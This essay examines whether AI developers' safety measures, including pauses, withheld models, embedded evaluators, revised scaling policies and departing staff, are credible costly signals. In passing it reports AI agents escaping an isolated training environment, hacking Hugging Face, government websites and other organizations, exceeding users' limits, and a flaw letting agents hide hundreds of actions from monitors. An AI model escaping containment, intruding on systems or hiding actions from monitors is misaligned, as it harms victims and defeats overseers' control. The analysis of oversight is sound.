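A delay loses a sincere company and an insincere one the same sales, but the sincere company also values the added safety, so its net cost is lower. If, to use invented figures, a delay loses each company $500 million in sales and the sincere one thinks the added safety is worth $250 million, its net cost is $250 million, while the insincere company's is the full $500 million.

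| Benefit of being believed | Sincere company (net cost $250 million) | Insincere company (net cost $500 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Carries on | Carries on |
| $300 million | Delays | Carries on |
| $600 million | Delays | Delays |

A delay distinguishes a sincere company from an insincere one only in the middle row. When a share sale or a hostile Congress makes a reputation for caution very valuable, both kinds delay. An accident can also lead both to delay. If carrying on would add $400 million to the damages a company expects to pay in court, the net cost of delay to an insincere company is only $100 million, so a benefit of $300 million is now enough to make it delay.

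A statement can be informative even when the speaker gives up nothing by making it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models such a statement from an expert to a decision-maker with somewhat different aims. Suppose the danger from AI lies between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. Legislators want rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, and the company wants them stricter by 0.1. The company cannot credibly report the exact level, because legislators would expect it to add a little, but it can credibly say "low" or "high". For a bias of *b*, the line between the two falls at ½ − 2*b*, or 0.3 in this case. Legislators who hear "low" set strictness at 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and those who hear "high" set it at 0.65. If the danger is 0.3, the company wants strictness of 0.4, which is halfway between those two settings,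 so it has no reason to shade its answer either way.

This company says "high" 70 per cent of the time, and legislators learn something from it, though less than the company knows. If the bias reaches 0.25, the line above which the company says "high" falls to zero. It would then say "high" whatever the danger, and sensible legislators would ignore it. Reassurance from a company that wants laxer rules loses its value in the same way.

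### Pauses and withheld models

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it stopped all training of its most capable models because one of them had got out of an environment that was meant to be isolated and reached an outside chatbot. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and ended on 1 October.

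OpenAI's pause lasted eleven days, about 3 per cent of a year, and the company kept using its computers. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that it set teams of agents to attack its own defences, and that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet. The company needed to fix those weaknesses whatever it thought about extinction. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and carrying on unchanged after that would have made a negligence case against it easy. A good lawyer would have recommended both pauses for that reason, even with no opinion about superintelligence. California did sue in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control.

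OpenAI's later actions are somewhat better evidence. It now trains its frontier models without internet access, which makes training less convenient, and says it will continue to do so until it has adequate safeguards. It also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Any of those organizations might sue. But outsiders were already finding such incidents, and a victim who hears about one from someone else is likely to be angrier.

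At the end of September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within users' limits in internal tests. Giving up a flagship release costs far more than 11 days of training. But businesses are unlikely to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, and its maker may be liable for what it does. The decision shows that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a product, though a company worried only about lawsuits and refunds might have done the same.

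Anthropic's August measures have the same weakness. The company halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, but only after disclosing that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests.

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became widely known. No accident had prompted Anthropic to wait, no court, regulator or journalist was pressing it to, and hardly anyone knew the model existed. The delay is probably the best costly signal in any frontier developer's record, although nobody at Anthropic could have known how much it would cost, and a company with few staff and no product may not have been ready to launch.

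Restricted releases are harder to judge. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in the spring of 2026, it lost sales and avoided giving criminals a tool for finding software flaws. But a company short of computing power loses little by serving fewer customers, and chosen customers may pay well for access others can't have. OpenAI limits Astra's hacking abilities but still sells most of the product.

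The six-week training delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November did not follow a new accident either, but the company's shares rose that day. If shareholders do not penalize a delay, a company that does not believe its own warnings can delay training as easily as one that does.

### Outside evaluators

In September both Amodei and Altman promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests models for deception, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why such access matters. Outsiders used to test a finished model shortly before its release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It also misses what a model does while the company uses it internally, and cannot show whether the company's monitors cover every use.

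This kind of access comes close to meeting Spence's condition because it is riskier for a company with more to hide, but only if the evaluators can examine whatever they choose and publish what they find.

Anthropic has given METR, an outside evaluator, broad access and substantial freedom to publish. By 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these publicly, though it cannot reveal the redacted text. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews the risk of chemical and biological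 weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, so Anthropic may have improved its terms partly because the dispute had become public. But it had been admitting reviewers long before the pledge. According to METR's list of reviews, METR assessed an Anthropic report on AI sabotage in October 2025 and spent three weeks attacking the company's monitoring systems in March 2026. Those reviews are better evidence than the September promise, since Anthropic agreed to them before the summer's accidents made outside scrutiny popular.

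OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, under what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

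The limits on publishing differ by assessor. Apollo can report unfavourable findings and explain how redactions affected them, but it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main reason for having evaluators inside.

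OpenAI answers that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It presents the project as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks for much less than Altman did. In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, points to a footnote in which OpenAI itself concedes that METR's task is narrower than the one METR proposed.

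The companies have a legitimate worry about secrets leaking. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A frontier developer could reasonably refuse to let outsiders copy its source code. But the risk of leaks is a much weaker reason to make an evaluator who is already in the building tell management before talking to an engineer.

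In September, Conrad Stosz of Transluce doubted whether evaluators could investigate thoroughly on terms that left them independent. He told the Associated Press, in an article carried by the Los Angeles Times, that it was "a little ambiguous what embedded evaluators means". His doubt is serious because the companies choose their evaluators, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle even if nobody asks. Two months later, Transluce accepted OpenAI's six-week pilot. OpenAI did not choose only friendly evaluators, since Transluce had recently revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites.

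On 18 September, more than 100 researchers, including Hinton, proposed a standard of independence for evaluators. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wanted evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, that do no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay does not depend on their findings. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and it raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in six months. If it lost Anthropic's goodwill, it would keep its income but lose its access.

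Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, which is a much worse fit. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have been partners since December 2025 in bringing Claude to Accenture's corporate clients. Each expects to put at least $1 billion into the evaluation work over five years. Anthropic says the money for such work should eventually come from pooled or government funds.

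Short visits can still turn up embarrassing facts that a company seeking only the appearance of scrutiny would not want found. In a review published on 22 October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, reported on three weeks spent attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring. Among other flaws, they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has repaired the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

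### Promises changed and computing spent

A promise is good evidence of a company's sincerity only if breaking it would hurt the company. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for each new level of danger in its models. It promised to define the fourth level of safeguards before its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the policy still lacked the detailed warning signs for the fourth that Anthropic had promised. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the current version set thresholds for the fourth level. The main list of changes on its website did not mention that it had dropped the original promise, though a marked-up document linked from the same page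 did.

The change of February 2026 was larger. The original policy committed Anthropic to stop developing models if it could not make them safe enough. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It made this change openly and added regular risk reports, parts of which METR reviews, but reporting a danger costs much less than stopping work because of it. The old promise had earned the company trust for more than two years without requiring it to stop, and Anthropic withdrew the promise as its models were becoming dangerous enough for it to matter. An insincere company would do the same, but so might a sincere one that had decided stopping alone would make things worse. The change therefore counts against Anthropic mainly because it shows that the company's next unilateral promise will be worth little.

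OpenAI has a similar history. In July 2023 it promised a team working on the control of superhuman AI a fifth of the computing power it had already secured, over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, after the team had broken up, that the team never received close to that much. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. About two months after Altman's offer of employee-level access, OpenAI published terms that fell short of it.

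Spending is a useful check on these promises, because a company has to take the money or computing from something else. In one sampled week, about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research computing went to safety. That week may have been unusual, and the figure probably understates the effort, since training a large model takes a great deal of computing while much safety research needs skilled researchers and small experiments. The share is still low for a company whose chief executive thought a swarm of agents might take over the internet within a year. Monthly figures would be much more informative, because a company whose leaders grow more worried should devote a growing share to safety.

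Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei wrote that companies must slow down. It had finished most of the work before he published, and METR had tested the model. Holding the model back would have been strong evidence of sincerity, because a delay two months before the share sale would have cost Anthropic a great deal. Releasing it is only weak evidence of insincerity, because Amodei had asked the companies to slow down together and had never offered to do it alone.

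### Employees who left and employees who stayed

An employee's sacrifice is evidence of what that employee believes. Alexander recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. By his own account, the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not enforce such agreements, but he expected the loss when he refused, so his refusal is still evidence of his beliefs. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before its shares went on sale, and probably gave up millions. Both men gained a public platform, and Kokotajlo now runs an advocacy group, but few people who thought the danger was nonsense would give up that much money for a platform.

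The departures of Kokotajlo and Coxon are good evidence that people with inside knowledge are afraid, but they don't count in the companies' favor. Coxon left because he thought Anthropic was "gambling with our lives". The two departures are also less independent than they seem, because Kokotajlo advised Coxon before he resigned.

Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 per cent, has stayed at Anthropic. He may have stayed because he thinks he can reduce the danger better from inside, or because he likes his work and his shares. Giving his estimate in public carries little risk for him, since his chief executive says similar things.

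Mikita Balesni took a greater risk. While working at OpenAI, he wrote that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans, in a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI dismissed him around the beginning of October, along with Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had also voiced alarm. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says managers told him he had lost his job over how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job".

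OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It says the three employees broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and it endorsed the recommendations in their open letter, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether the denial is true, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Either way, the dismissals make silence among the remaining staff harder to interpret. An engineer who says nothing may have no concerns, or may fear being fired after three colleagues spoke up and lost their jobs. Evaluators who depend on frank conversations with employees have the same problem.

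### The argument against stopping alone

The companies answer most of these criticisms with the same argument, that if a careful developer stops, others will carry on and someone less careful will build the most powerful AI. Altman made a version of this argument to Musk in 2015, with Google in mind as the rival, and Anthropic relied on it when it weakened its promise to pause.

The argument can be right, but it depends on how much competition makes everyone hurry. Suppose a careful company working without pressure would run a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and its rival 15 per cent. If the careful company quits, the risk is 15 per cent. If it stays, it has a 60 per cent chance of getting there first, but the race adds 2 percentage points to the risk whoever wins. The total is then

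0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 17% = 14%

and staying is slightly safer. If the race adds 4 points instead of 2, the total is 16 per cent, and the careful company would do more good by leaving. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A company that profits from staying will find it easy to believe in the smaller figure.

Every developer can also make the same argument about its rivals. They cannot all be the most careful, so some must be wrong about their rivals or themselves. A developer that relies on the argument should therefore give the public a way to compare its care with that of its rivals, and the obvious way is to allow evaluators real access.

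The argument excuses only some conduct, so what a company does can still be evidence of its motives. A developer worried about losing its place to a careless rival has no reason to oppose a rule that binds the rival too. OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 in 2024 and Anthropic's effort to soften the same bill are therefore hard to reconcile with the argument, unless the companies thought the rule would not work or would leave foreign rivals free to overtake them. The argument also does not excuse refusing safeguards that take no time from research, such as letting evaluators speak freely to staff.

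It also gives a company a reason to keep up with its rivals but no reason to pull ahead of them. Anthropic accepted this in 2023, when it wrote that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI and had waited to release Claude until the gap between it and other public models had narrowed. A developer that is four months ahead can stop for three months and still lead. OpenAI stopped alone for 11 days in September and remained at the frontier, and Anthropic decided in the autumn that it could stop for at least six weeks. A company that says it cannot stop alone should therefore say how long it could pause without falling behind, and let someone else measure its lead.
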